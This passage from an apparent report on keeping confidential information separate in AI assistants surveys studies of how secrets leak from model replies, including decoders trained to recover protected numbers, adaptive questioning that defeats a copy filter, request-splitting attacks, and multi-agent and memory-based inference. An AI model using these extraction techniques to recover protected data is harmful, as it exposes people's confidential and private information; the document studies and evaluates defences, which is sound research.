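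Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested whether an observer can learn a secret from a model's replies. They gave a model a random number and told it never to reveal the number or hint at it. The observer sent the model ordinary requests and had to guess the number from the text of the replies alone. Beforehand, the observer could experiment with the same public model, using invented secrets. The researchers used those experiments to train a second, smaller model, called a decoder, to work out a secret from the replies.

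They tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They first asked for the secrets directly, in increasingly forceful ways. None of the 160 attempts revealed a secret, so all eight models passed the usual test.

Then they made harmless requests, such as for lists of random numbers, recipes and quiz questions. The best results were:

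| Length of secret | Recovered from ordinary replies | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 100% on six models | 10% |
| 2 digits | 100% on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | 82% on Claude Opus 4.6, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

For each model and secret length, the researchers report the request and decoder that worked best, so an observer who chose badly would do worse. The decoders for two-digit secrets had seen every test value during training. A real observer could also train on every value, since there are only 100. For the 82 percent result, the decoder had seen none of the test values, so it must have learned how Opus treats protected numbers in general. Each request in that test built on the digits already guessed. Without this, the observer recovered 44 percent.

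When the number had eight digits, the observer learned mostly the beginning of it. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the observer got the first digit right every time. In a price, the first digit is also the most useful, because Omar would learn from it that Alder's offer is between 50 and 59 euros.

Lists of random numbers leaked by far the most, while open-ended writing and short conversations leaked almost nothing about longer secrets. The firm could reasonably ask why Omar wants so many random numbers. But Fairoze and colleagues also tested six of the models on 178 requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. This time the secret was a single digit, and the researchers removed every digit from the replies before decoding them. The decoder still found the secret in 61 percent of cases for Opus and 79 percent for Flash-Lite, against 10 percent by chance. The best remaining clue was the reply's meaning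 for these two models and its length for the other four. The test shows that removing numbers from the replies isn't enough to prevent leaks, but with only ten possible secrets and 80 test cases, it doesn't show that anyone could recover a takeover price this way.

### How avoiding a number gives it away

The researchers suggest that models leak a number because they avoid it. A model that must protect 50 tends to leave it out even where it would be harmless, such as in a list of random numbers. Suppose the model picks evenly from the numbers 00 to 99 but never picks 50. After 200 picks, about 13 other numbers would also be missing by chance. After 500, fewer than one other number would be missing on average, so the gap at 50 is easy to see. Real models pick some numbers more often than others, so the decoder has to learn each model's pattern.

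Fairoze and colleagues call this avoidance *suppression* and measure it as

$$\text{suppression} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{P_{\text{uniform}}}$$

where $P(\text{secret})$ is how often the protected number appears among the numbers of that length that the model writes, and $P_{\text{uniform}}$ is how often it would appear by chance. A value of 1 means that the model never writes the secret. Opus scored 0.63, so it wrote its secret about 37 percent as often as chance would predict.

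Models that suppressed their secret more also leaked it more. Across the eight models, the rank correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean both measures put the models in the same order. But most of this correlation comes from the gap between models that leak and models that hardly leak. Among three leaky models the relationship was unclear, and Opus leaked more than GPT-5.4 although it avoided its secret less.

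A second experiment gives better evidence for the explanation. The researchers added several other numbers of the same length to the context but didn't ask the model to protect them. On the leaky models, the decoder found the protected number far more often than chance, but never did better than chance on the others. If the leak came just from numbers being in the context, the others should have leaked too.

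The researchers also varied the instruction. The next table shows how many digits of a two-digit secret the decoder got right, where chance is 10 percent:

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, formal confidentiality policy | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Standard instruction | 43% | 42% | 70% |
| One short line asking for privacy | 5% | 17% | 69% |
| Secret listed in a file of confidential notes | 4% | 8% | 66% |

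For Opus and GPT-5.4, the sternest instruction made the secret easiest to recover, while Gemini leaked about equally under every instruction. The low figures may exaggerate how much a casual instruction helps. The researchers trained the decoder only on the standard instruction, so it may have missed signs of the secret under the others. Each figure also comes from only ten different secrets. The firm shouldn't soften its instructions because of this table, since the assistant might then state the plan outright.

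Training may strengthen the effect. Fairoze and colleagues followed an open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, through its stages of training. They measured the decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret, where 6.64 bits means it has learned nothing. That uncertainty fell from 2.91 bits before the model learned to follow instructions to 1.37 bits at the end, and most of the drop came when the model learned to imitate example answers. This fits the idea that a model's attempt to follow instructions causes part of the leak, but the result comes from one model, which leaked a great deal even before that training.

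### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found a similar effect with words. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A guesser, in most tests the same model, then compared two stories written with different secrets and guessed which one went with a given word.

No story contained its secret word, but the guesser still picked the right word 79 percent of the time for Llama 4 and 78 percent for Opus 4.6, where chance is 50 percent. One model with the secret "violin" wrote about an old stringed instrument and a bow. The guesser also named the word without any options to choose from for 14 of 30 stories by Opus, with up to 20 attempts per story.

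Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid every theme and image connected with the word. The guesser's accuracy fell well below 50 percent for most models, and to 25 percent for Opus, because the stories had moved so far from the secret that the guesser kept choosing the wrong word. When the secret was "patience", for example, Opus wrote about a furious man smashing a plate and speeding down a road. An observer who knows that Opus is avoiding its secret can reverse each guess and be right 75 percent of the time. But avoidance did make the exact word much harder to name. Across all seven models, the guesser named it for 2 of 210 stories, down from 45.

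Several results favour instructions. Telling the model not to reveal the word reduced the accuracy by 20 to 27 percentage points for three models but made no difference for Opus. Short jokes leaked nothing, mainly because models tell the same few jokes whatever the secret is, and most models' five-paragraph essays leaked little or nothing. Giving the model a second word to concentrate on also helped. For Llama 4, guesses about the real secret fell to chance, and the stories leaked the second word instead.

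A business answer is usually more like an essay than a story, so Omar may learn less from it than these figures suggest. But if he asks for an open-ended note on what might happen to Birch next year, the assistant has to choose which possibilities to discuss. Omar would learn something from a note that dwells on takeovers, and he might also learn something from one that covers every possibility except a takeover.

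In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told small open models to avoid a concept and trained simple classifiers to detect it in the models' internal vectors. The concept was easier to detect than when the prompt didn't bring it up, even in replies that successfully avoided the word, and it measurably affected the text. In the vector for the last token, the trace faded in the deeper layers, but it stayed strong when the model was free to discuss the concept. The instruction therefore had some effect inside the model as well as on its choice of words. Omar can't see these vectors, so the experiment helps explain how a leak could arise but doesn't measure what he could learn.

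Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that telling a model not to mention something can make it more likely to do so. The effect grew when a long or related text followed the instruction, and repeating the instruction helped the model comply.

### Personal memories in ordinary emails

Because real secrets are rarely random numbers or single words, Fairoze and colleagues also tested personal memories from CIMemories, such as health conditions and financial events. They gave Opus 4.6 a random selection of 15 facts about a user and had it write ordinary messages on the user's behalf. A classifier then predicted from each message whether a particular memory had been in the context.

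The classifier's score, called its advantage, is the share of memories it correctly detected minus the share it wrongly reported. Random guessing scores 0. The classifier scored 0.319, while a model that looked only for memories mentioned in the text scored 0.058. In one case, Opus wrote an email to a performance review committee about changes in the user's productivity. The classifier detected a memory about two books on adoption, a subject the email never discusses.

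The classifier's advantage of 0.319 is far from perfect. It detected 64 percent of the memories that were present but also reported about 32 percent of those that weren't. When the researchers made it as cautious as the text-only judge, it found 14 percent of the memories, compared with the judge's 8.2 percent. The test also covered only one user's profile and asked only whether a memory was present. But even an uncertain inference can expose something private, for example if an insurer learned from an email that its writer had probably told an assistant about a pregnancy.

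### Facts recovered without copying

A system can state a fact in new words and still pass a test that looks only for copied text. The eight-word filter that Liu and colleagues tested failed this way.

The 192 documents came from Wikipedia and scientific papers, and the attacker never saw the questions used to check which facts it had recovered. Without the filter, Qwen3-8B copied at least 20 tokens in a row in 55 percent of sessions, and the attacker recovered 60.0 percent of the hidden facts in three requests. The filter cut the copying to 0.0 percent of sessions, but the attacker still recovered 48.3 percent of the facts.

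The figure was 3.3 percent after one request and 5.0 percent after two, so someone who tested the filter with a single request would have thought it worked almost perfectly. The result comes from 40 sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 37 and 61 percent. The attacker did much better on Wikipedia articles than on scientific papers, perhaps because the model already knew some of the Wikipedia facts.

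In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested an instruction not to expose facts that were available only from the database. To exclude what the model already knew, they compared attacks with and without the relevant document in the context. With up to seven requests, including the document raised the recovery rate for Qwen3-8B by 43.3 percentage points without the instruction and by 45.8 points with it. The instruction had no clear effect on three other models either. All four have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models probably follow such an instruction better. The large models that Fairoze and colleagues questioned directly revealed nothing, but they didn't try a series of adaptive requests for facts from a document.

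### How far the results apply to the firm

The guessing game gives the observer several advantages. Omar would have to know how long the secret is, because a decoder for two-digit numbers can't produce a three-digit one. He would also have to know which model the firm uses, although a decoder trained on one leaky model partly worked on others. And he would have to pay for the experiments needed to develop a decoder, which cost about $7 for two-digit secrets on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and over $33,000 for eight-digit secrets on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those sums are small compared with what someone could earn by knowing about a takeover, and the same decoder works against everyone who uses that model.

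The leak also depends on the instructions naming the value that the model should protect, because a general request to be discreet gives it no particular number to avoid. Even when the instruction named the secret, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast never leaked more than chance at four digits or more. We can't tell whether this is because they are smaller models. Holtzman and West found no leakage in the smallest Llama models they tested and a great deal in the 70-billion-parameter one. If size is the reason, the firm would have to use a less capable assistant to get this protection.

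A realistic context makes the secret harder to recover from some models. When the researchers moved a two-digit secret from an explicit instruction into a file of notes that contained other numbers, the decoder's success rate fell from 38 to 3 percent on Opus and from 49 to 1 percent on GPT-5.4, which is no better than chance. On Gemini 3.1 Pro it stayed above 50 percent. The results therefore depend heavily on which model the firm uses, and a newer model could be better or worse.

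Fairoze and colleagues varied the instruction and removed digits from the replies, but neither change reliably stopped the leak. They didn't test any defence that a company might deploy, such as making all replies the same length or changing them slightly at random. They suggest training a model to write a protected number exactly as often as any other. This could work for a four-digit code, which has only 10,000 possibilities, but nobody can list every possible takeover plan. The researchers don't know whether training on many examples would generalise to new secrets.

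All of this concerns replies to harmless requests. Fairoze and colleagues also found that an outsider who can plant instructions in the context can get much more information, including complete Social Security numbers that the models had refused to disclose when asked.

### What an instruction to keep a secret can achieve

The firm might want any of four things when it asks the assistant to keep Alder's plan separate. One is to keep the plan out of the context, as it would for Omar's summary of Birch's year. An instruction can't do that, because the plan is already in the context when the model processes the instruction.

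An instruction also can't guarantee that the plan has no effect on a valuation of Birch, and it may add an effect of its own. Suppose the public accounts and share price point to 50 euros, which is also Alder's offer. An assistant that avoids the protected number might say 47 or 53 instead. To ensure the plan has no effect, the firm needs to withhold it or block attention to it.

An instruction is most useful when the assistant has to use the plan without disclosing it. It can stop a good model from stating the plan to most people who ask, which may be enough for a single question from someone who isn't trying to find out. But a determined observer can still learn something over many answers, and Omar can still draw his own conclusion when the assistant tells him not to buy Birch shares.

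The firm can solve that last problem by having the assistant tell all staff to ask the compliance officer before buying shares in any company. Omar then gets the same reply about Birch as about every other company, and the assistant no longer needs the plan to answer him.

Finally, the firm may want Lee's advice on Alder's bid to make no use of Birch's accounts. The assistant could follow an instruction not to mention the accounts and still recommend a higher price because of the profits it found in them. Lee is allowed to read both files, so the answer wouldn't disclose any secrets to him and would pass a test for leaks.

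## Can rules on single items prevent harmful combinations?

Lee's advice on Alder's bid could draw on Birch's accounts without breaking any of the firm's access rules, because each rule only sets who may read one file, and the harm comes from using the files together.

People who defend rules on single items can reply that the firm should take Lee off one of the lists. Software can enforce such a rule exactly, and an auditor can confirm that it did. Critics answer that this works only for combinations that somebody has foreseen. Almost any item might be harmful when combined with another, and a firm that restricted every such item couldn't do any work.

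### The inference problem

Database researchers have long studied such combinations as the *inference problem*. Suppose Omar is allowed to see three items. An invoice shows that the firm will earn 4 million euros, or 1 percent of the deal's value, from "Project Heron". A calendar entry lists a Project Heron meeting about Birch. A public register shows that Birch has 8 million shares. The deal is therefore worth 400 million euros, or 50 euros a share, which is the price in Alder's plan. Omar never opened the plan, and the price does not appear in any of the three items.

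A general fact can let someone infer a hidden item from items they are allowed to see. The database theory paper *On the Interaction of Functional and Inclusion Dependencies with Independence Atoms* (2021) gives the example of a hospital that wants to hide that a patient named Jack had an angiogram. Staff may see Jack's name and may see that angiograms take place. But if every patient on a diagnostic programme has every examination in it, anyone who learns that Jack is on the programme and that it includes angiograms can infer that he had one.

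Thuraisingham, Cadenhead and colleagues note that an inference can depend partly on what the user already knew, and that knowledge may not be in the database. If Omar heard the name "Project Heron" over lunch, he doesn't need the calendar entry, and no access rule could have accounted for that.

### A military secret from public print

In 1951 the CIA paid a group at Yale University to find out how much the Soviet Union could learn about American forces with little effort. Sherman Kent, who worked in the agency's Office of National Estimates, describes the exercise in *The Yale Report*. A historian and 15 recruits from seven departments spent 99 person-weeks over one summer reading only unclassified printed material. They produced 627 pages on the size, organisation, weapons and location of American forces. They also correctly identified the Navy's first unit able to deliver an atomic bomb,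 a fact the Navy had classified as secret.

Kent told the CIA's director that public sources contained enough to piece together an "all-but-complete gross order of battle", a broad list of the country's military units and their strength. After quickly going over the report's conclusions with one of the group, he guessed that it was about 90 percent correct. President Truman soon told reporters that newspapers and magazines had revealed 95 percent of the country's secret information, which was not a measured figure either.

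The exercise is weaker evidence about combinations than it first appears, because officials had already released most of the material, formally or informally. Much of what the group found was therefore no longer secret, even as individual items. The rules on single items had failed more simply, in that documents kept their old classification after their contents became public.

The group's estimate of the nuclear stockpile is a better test, since no public source gave the number. A physicist calculated how much plutonium and uranium the country could have produced and arrived at about 1,500 bombs, which was too high. He had missed two public sources. One of them, a Canadian report on a spy ring, gave the reactors' power levels. Kent believed an expert with both sources could have worked out the number accurately. Combining items can therefore reveal a closely guarded secret, but only if someone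 finds the right ones and knows how to use them.

Language models make the search much easier. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) describes how competitors and investors can use a company's filings, job adverts and other public traces to infer a pending acquisition. But the paper's tests show how easily someone can mistake a good guess for a leak. Six systems, four of them language models, answered 128 questions about 16 invented firms. On 56 of the questions, no system ever gave the right answer, and always giving the most common answer would have earned most of each system's score. If Omar correctly says that someone will bid for Birch, he may have pieced it together, or he may just know that companies like Birch often attract bids.

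### The Chinese Wall policy

Some harmful combinations are easy to foresee. A firm that advises both sides of a takeover knows that nobody should work with both clients' files, even if it doesn't mind which side a particular analyst works for. Suppose Noor, a new analyst, could help either client. The firm adds her to both lists of readers, so Dana, Lee and Noor may read Alder's plan, and Omar, Lee and Noor may read Birch's accounts. The label combination rule then permits the combination the firm wants to prevent, because a memo based on both files may go to anyone who is on both lists, which now means Lee and Noor.

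Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) expressed the missing rule mathematically. They group all the files about one company together, then put companies whose interests conflict into a *conflict class*. In their examples these are competitors, such as two oil companies, but the firm can do the same with the two sides of a takeover. A person may open any company's files to begin with. After that, the software allows a new file $r$ only if, for every file $c$ the person has already opened,

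$$x_c \neq x_r \quad \text{or} \quad y_c = y_r$$

where $x$ is a file's conflict class and $y$ is the company it concerns. The new file must belong to a different class from each earlier file or to the same company. Suppose the firm also advises a bank that has nothing to do with the takeover:

| Noor asks for | Companies whose files she has opened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's plan | none | allowed |
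| Alder's board minutes | Alder | allowed, same company |
| The bank's budget | Alder | allowed, different class |
| Birch's accounts | Alder, the bank | refused |

If Noor had opened Birch's accounts first, the software would have allowed those and refused Alder's plan. Her permission depends on what she has already opened, which a list attached to one file can't express.

The firm could avoid this by assigning Noor to Alder on her first day and leaving her off Birch's list. Brewer and Nash accept that ordinary access rules can enforce such an assignment. But suppose Omar falls ill and the firm wants Noor to take over his work on Birch. The lists show what she was allowed to read, not what she read, so nobody can tell from them whether the move is safe. Brewer and Nash use a similar case to argue that the Bell–LaPadula model can't fully represent their policy. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Enforcement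 of Chinese Walls* (1992) discusses enforcing the policy with a lattice of labels.

The policy also has to cover what people write. Suppose Noor copies part of Alder's plan into the bank's file, and a colleague who has read Birch's accounts opens that file. Neither of them has opened both Alder's and Birch's files, but the colleague now knows about the takeover. Brewer and Nash therefore let a person write to a company's file only if that person can't read another company's confidential information. This rule is severe, because once Noor has opened Alder's and the bank's files, she can no longer write to either. Kessler's *On the Chinese Wall Model* (1992) instead proposed adding new conflicts as information moves. For example, once Noor had copied part of Alder's plan into the bank's file, that file could be treated as conflicting with Birch's.

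A firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class. If the class contains only Alder and Birch, two analysts would be enough, but if every analyst chooses Alder, nobody can open Birch's files. The policy also rules out Lee's position, so the firm would need an exception for anyone who has to compare the two companies.

A refusal can itself reveal information. If the conflict class exists only because of the takeover, Noor can infer a connection between the companies when the software refuses to show her Birch's accounts. Brewer and Nash suggest using the business sectors in stock exchange listings as classes. If Alder and Birch are in the same sector, Noor would expect a refusal anyway and could not infer anything about a bid from it.

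### Records for people and for contexts

To apply the rule, software has to record which files each person has opened. Brewer and Nash use a table with a row for each person and a column for each file. Each cell starts as false and becomes true when that person opens that file.

With an assistant, people can learn what is in a file without opening it. Suppose Noor has read Birch's accounts, and Dana adds her to a chat in which the assistant has already summarised Alder's plan. Noor never requests the plan, so her row in the table doesn't change, but she can now read the summary. The firm therefore needs a record for each context as well as for each person:

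| Record | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Noor | no | yes |
| Dana's chat | yes | no |
| Noor after joining the chat | yes | yes |

The software has to compare the first two records before it adds Noor, and it has to update both kinds of record. If Noor reads an answer that the assistant wrote with the plan in its context, her record should show that she has seen information about Alder, even if the answer doesn't mention the plan. The same applies to saved memories and summaries. Otherwise, the assistant could bring the plan into a new conversation whose record is still empty.

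*APPA* (2026), a design for controlling agents, includes rules of this kind. A company can forbid a tool call once a certain action has taken place. The log of actions only grows, so nothing the agent does afterwards can make the call acceptable. Only someone with authority to waive that particular condition can allow the call, and the waiver covers that one call. The advisory firm could use such a waiver to let Lee compare the files once without permanently exempting him.

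No system can record everything a person learns. Brewer and Nash count only information that the person has accessed on the computer. If Omar tells Noor about Birch's profits over lunch, the table still shows that she is free to work for Alder.

### Why two separate runs can break the rule

Blocking attention doesn't remove the need for these records. This follows from how the two methods work, so it needs no experiment to confirm it. Neither Russinovich nor Brewer and Nash makes this argument about language models.

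An attention barrier applies to a single run of the model. Noor's rule is "either client, but not both". If the barrier covers neither file, the answer can draw on both, and if it covers both, Noor can't work for either client. The software therefore has to block one file, but the rule doesn't determine which one until Noor chooses.

Suppose Noor asks two questions in two separate conversations. In the first, the software blocks Birch's accounts, and the assistant tells her that Alder would pay up to 60 euros a share. In the second, it blocks Alder's plan, and the assistant tells her that Birch's unpublished profits justify a price of 65. Each answer meets the strict standard of non-interference, because changing the blocked file wouldn't change the probability of any answer in that run. But Noor now has

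$$A_1 = f(\text{plan}), \qquad A_2 = g(\text{accounts})$$

and anything she works out from $A_1$ and $A_2$ together can depend on both files. She knows that Alder's limit is 5 euros below what Birch is worth, which either side would very much like to know. Neither run made that comparison. Whoever merges the answers makes it, whether that is Noor or an agent that gives the two questions to separate models and combines the results.

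The software could look up Noor's record before each run to decide which file to block. This would work, but the barrier would then only enforce a decision based on the record. Withholding one file has the same limitation, and so do separate memories such as ChatGPT Health's if one person can read the output from both sides.

In 1989, Brewer and Nash warned against keeping a separate history for each combination of a user and a program, because a user could then access information about two conflicting companies by using a different program for each. A new conversation with an assistant is like a new program in this respect, so Noor's history has to carry over from one conversation to the next.

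Even then, Dana could read the plan, Omar could read the accounts, and they could tell each other what they had read. Neither person's record would show a violation, so the firm has to forbid that conversation another way.

### Combinations in an assistant's memory

An assistant may combine items even when no one is trying to obtain a secret. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 invented cases. In each case, several earlier conversations together reveal something sensitive about a user that no single conversation reveals.

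In one case, an assistant saves memories from four conversations. The first records that a code name stands for a neighbourhood centre's repayment schedule for people behind on their rent. The second links the user's next payment to a particular sequence of payments, the third links that sequence to the code name, and the fourth gives a date. The user later asks for a message to a letting office about changing a payment date. Together, the memories imply that the user is in arrears, which the message doesn't need to mention. A filter that checked each memory as the assistant saved it would have had little reason to stop any of them.

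Three models checked every case before the test. All three had to agree that no single conversation established the connection between the user and the service, and at least two had to find the full secret when they read all the conversations.

Yang and colleagues then tested six memory systems, using the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write the final answers for all of them. They told the model not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. The model answered each task three times, and they counted a case as disclosed if at least two answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

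The model disclosed the secret in 5.9 to 13.9 percent of cases, depending on the memory system, compared with 22.9 percent when it received the full conversations and zero when it had no history. Some of the memory systems had lower rates because they had lost the information. In the system with the lowest rate, all three parts of the secret reached the model in only about 60 percent of attempts. The memory systems also led to some disclosures that did not occur with the full conversations. With the system called A-Mem, the model disclosed the secret in 40 cases, including 15 in which it had kept the secret when it read the full conversations.

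The most informative test removed the clues that connect one memory with another. The researchers replaced names and codes that appeared in several records with a different label each time. They compared 207 cases in which the service, the place and the date all stayed visible:

| What the model received | Disclosed before | Disclosed after |
|---|---|---|
| Memories from A-Mem | 16.4% | 7.7% |
| Memories from MemGPT | 15.0% | 1.9% |
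| All conversations, listed one by one | 25.6% | 8.7% |

Every sensitive value was still in the context, so the drop came from breaking the connections between them. A rule based only on whether each value is sensitive would have treated the two versions the same.

These rates don't measure how often a real assistant would do this. The cases are artificial, other models judged the answers, and the researchers haven't systematically checked those judgements against human ones. The model also completed only 13.5 to 20.1 percent of the tasks with the six memory systems. In further tests on seven models with 3 to 31 billion parameters, the disclosure rate ranged from 0.7 to 20.1 percent. Larger models may be better at making the connection, at withholding it, or both.

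### One questioner and several agents

The person asking may also combine the information outside the system. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this with groups of agents in which each agent held a different table. In one example, the first agent's table links John to a customer number, the second's lists that customer's purchases of a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and the third's contains insurance claims. Someone who questions all three agents can infer that John has no diagnosed heart condition but is worried about his heart.

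The study used 119 scenarios, which included harmless combinations as well as sensitive ones, so an agent that refused everything would score badly. Qwen3-32B played the questioner. The agents used six defences, from simple step-by-step reasoning to a vote in which any one agent could block an answer. In the table, the first number is the share of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed to work out the secret, and the second is the share of harmless scenarios in which it got the right answer:

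| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Reasoning with a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
| The same, with past questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Estimating what the questioner knows | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
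| Several votes by one agent | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| A vote by all agents, with shared histories | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

A list of forbidden combinations did little by itself. Adding past questions helped GPT-5 a lot, Gemini slightly and Qwen not at all, so a record of past questions is useful only if the model reading it can work out what the next answer would add. The three strongest defences did much better, though most also blocked more harmless requests. Sharing histories among the agents gave the best balance for Gemini, but the agents still handled both the sensitive scenario and its harmless counterpart correctly in only 61.8 percent of pairs.

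Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan for finding each secret, so the agents faced nearly the worst case. Omar would have to discover for himself that an invoice and a share count are worth combining, but he could ask his colleagues as well as the assistant.

### Breaking the links

One reply is that the firm can leave most information available and remove whatever connects it. If the invoice used a different code name from the calendar, Omar couldn't connect the 4 million euros to Birch.

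Yang and colleagues compared this with four other measures, using two of the memory systems:

| Measure | Disclosed, A-Mem | Disclosed, MemGPT | Tasks completed, A-Mem | Tasks completed, MemGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 18.1% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 5.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Masking personal values | 0% | 0% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| Removing connecting clues | 5.6% | 1.4% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
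| Retrieving only one memory | 0% | 0% | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Filtering the finished answer | 0% | 0.3% | 27.8% | 28.1% |

Removing the clues hardly changed how many tasks the model completed, but the model refused more often and gave less helpful answers on tasks that depended on the content of the memories. The assistant needs some of the same connections to do its work. The output filter looks best, but the researchers gave it a description of what each task permitted, which someone at the firm would have to supply. Most of the improvement in completed tasks came from tasks that required leaving unrelated personal details out of the answer.

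Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, rewrite the clues in a text that together indicate a personal attribute, such as someone's job or age, but keep those the writer needs to make a point. This reduced a model's accuracy at inferring such attributes from 65.0 to 35.3 percent on one collection of online posts and from 60.7 to 41.0 percent on another.

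Making facts less precise can also help. Al Ameen replaced statements with true but vaguer ones, which hid facts from four language models with 40 percent less editing than deleting the statements required. For example, the firm might write "a fee in line with our usual terms" on the invoice. But he reports this result only for facts that a single document revealed, and the hardest cases here involve several documents.

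### Tracking what has been released

The firm could also leave the documents alone and record what each person has learned. Whether a person gets the next answer would then depend on what it adds to the earlier ones.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, provide a way to think about this. They distinguish a *security adversary*, who tries to make a model produce a forbidden answer, from an *inferential adversary*, who tries to learn something forbidden from answers that may all be acceptable. A filter can stop the first by recognising the forbidden answer. To stop the second, the firm has to measure how much the person's beliefs have changed. If $p_0$ is the probability that Omar gave the correct price before he asked his questions, and $p_1$ is the probability he gives it afterwards, their measure of leakage is

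$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

If his estimate rises from 10 to 90 percent, the leakage is about 2.0, using natural logarithms, but if it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 percent, the leakage is only 0.02, although both are ninefold increases. The measure gives more weight to a change that leaves him nearly certain.

In tests on older, small models, a questioner that asked only harmless-looking questions generally learned more, and was flagged less often, than one that tried to trick a model into giving the forbidden answer. Glukhov and colleagues also describe a defence that limits the expected leakage over a fixed number of questions by randomly returning empty answers, more often when an answer could reveal more. They prove that any defence with such a limit makes the model less useful to honest users, because the same fact can help both them and an attacker.

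*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that every agent in a chain can stay within its own limit on what it reveals while the chain reveals much more. Later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones produced, so the firm has to measure the final output as well.

Any software is also limited in how well it can detect inferences. *Database Security*, a 2010 history of the field, reports that researchers had shown the general inference problem to be unsolvable, and that a database becomes less usable as its owner adds controls. *Inference Detection in Database Systems* instead calls the general problem NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The software it describes therefore detects only five common types of inference, by auditing both the questions and the results. A firm can still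 check a short list of known combinations, as the Chinese Wall policy does.

Agents make the list harder to write. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may discover new sources while it works, so nobody knows in advance which items it will combine. It cites an attack that split legitimate requests into steps that were each harmless but together broke a security policy. The attack had a 71 percent success rate across 14 business scenarios. The paper calls the general problem "genuinely unsolved".

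Long histories may matter less than this suggests. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) counted the protected values that groups of agents disclosed over up to 20 turns. About 62 percent of first disclosures came between the first and third turn, and later turns added little. A firm might catch most direct leaks by watching the start of a conversation. But the study didn't count secrets that someone could derive by combining several answers, which is the case where a long history is most useful.

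### Restricting who receives the result

In 1951, the Pentagon couldn't track what each reader had learned, because it released its information to everyone. The advisory firm knows who works on each deal and can limit what each person receives. If Omar has no reason to see invoices for Project Heron, the firm can keep them from him without deciding whether an invoice is secret on its own. It only has to decide that he shouldn't have the invoice together with Birch's share count, which it can't take away from him.

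For messages to outsiders, the firm can choose which memories enter the context, as AirGapAgent does. But the model that selects them has to consider them as a set. In the rent example, the date and the code name each look harmless, so a model that approved them one at a time could pass on the whole secret.

Sometimes the firm needs to combine both clients' information, for example to check whether it may advise both Alder and Birch. It could run that comparison in a separate context that returns only "yes" or "no" to a compliance officer who works for neither client. The officer learns whether there is a conflict, and each client's analysts still see only that client's files.

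## What enforced separation costs and how it fails in use

If the firm gives each client's files a separate context, ordinary software must apply the same rule to every request, regardless of the model's assessment. Many security researchers trust only this kind of enforcement. *Information-flow control*, a Microsoft article for programmers, explains why: anything an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do by mistake or because an attacker's text told it to. Critics object that such rules block useful work and depend on labels that nobody maintains.

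Researchers have measured fairly well how much work separation blocks, mostly on AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test FIDES and SPA. There is much less evidence about how well labels work in a real office.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested agents on AgentDojo's four settings without any attacks, so every blocked action was a loss. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents based on OpenAI's o1 completed. The last column gives the share of tasks that are data-dependent, meaning their steps depend on what the agent reads.

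| Setting | No protection | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Slack (office chat) | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% | 42.9% |

Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed 84 percent of tasks and FIDES completed 61 percent. The paper's headline result is that FIDES does 16 percent better than a basic agent, but that agent also had to pass the checks and completed only 44 percent of tasks.

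FIDES fails some tasks because its planner has to work with variables it can't read, and others because its checks block actions the planner attempts. With the checks switched off, FIDES completed 78 percent of tasks, so hiding the data lowered completion by about 6 percentage points and the checks lowered it by another 17. With the older GPT-4o, hiding the data lowered completion by 24 points and the checks by 11. A better model therefore recovers much of the loss from hiding the data, but the checks still block forbidden actions.

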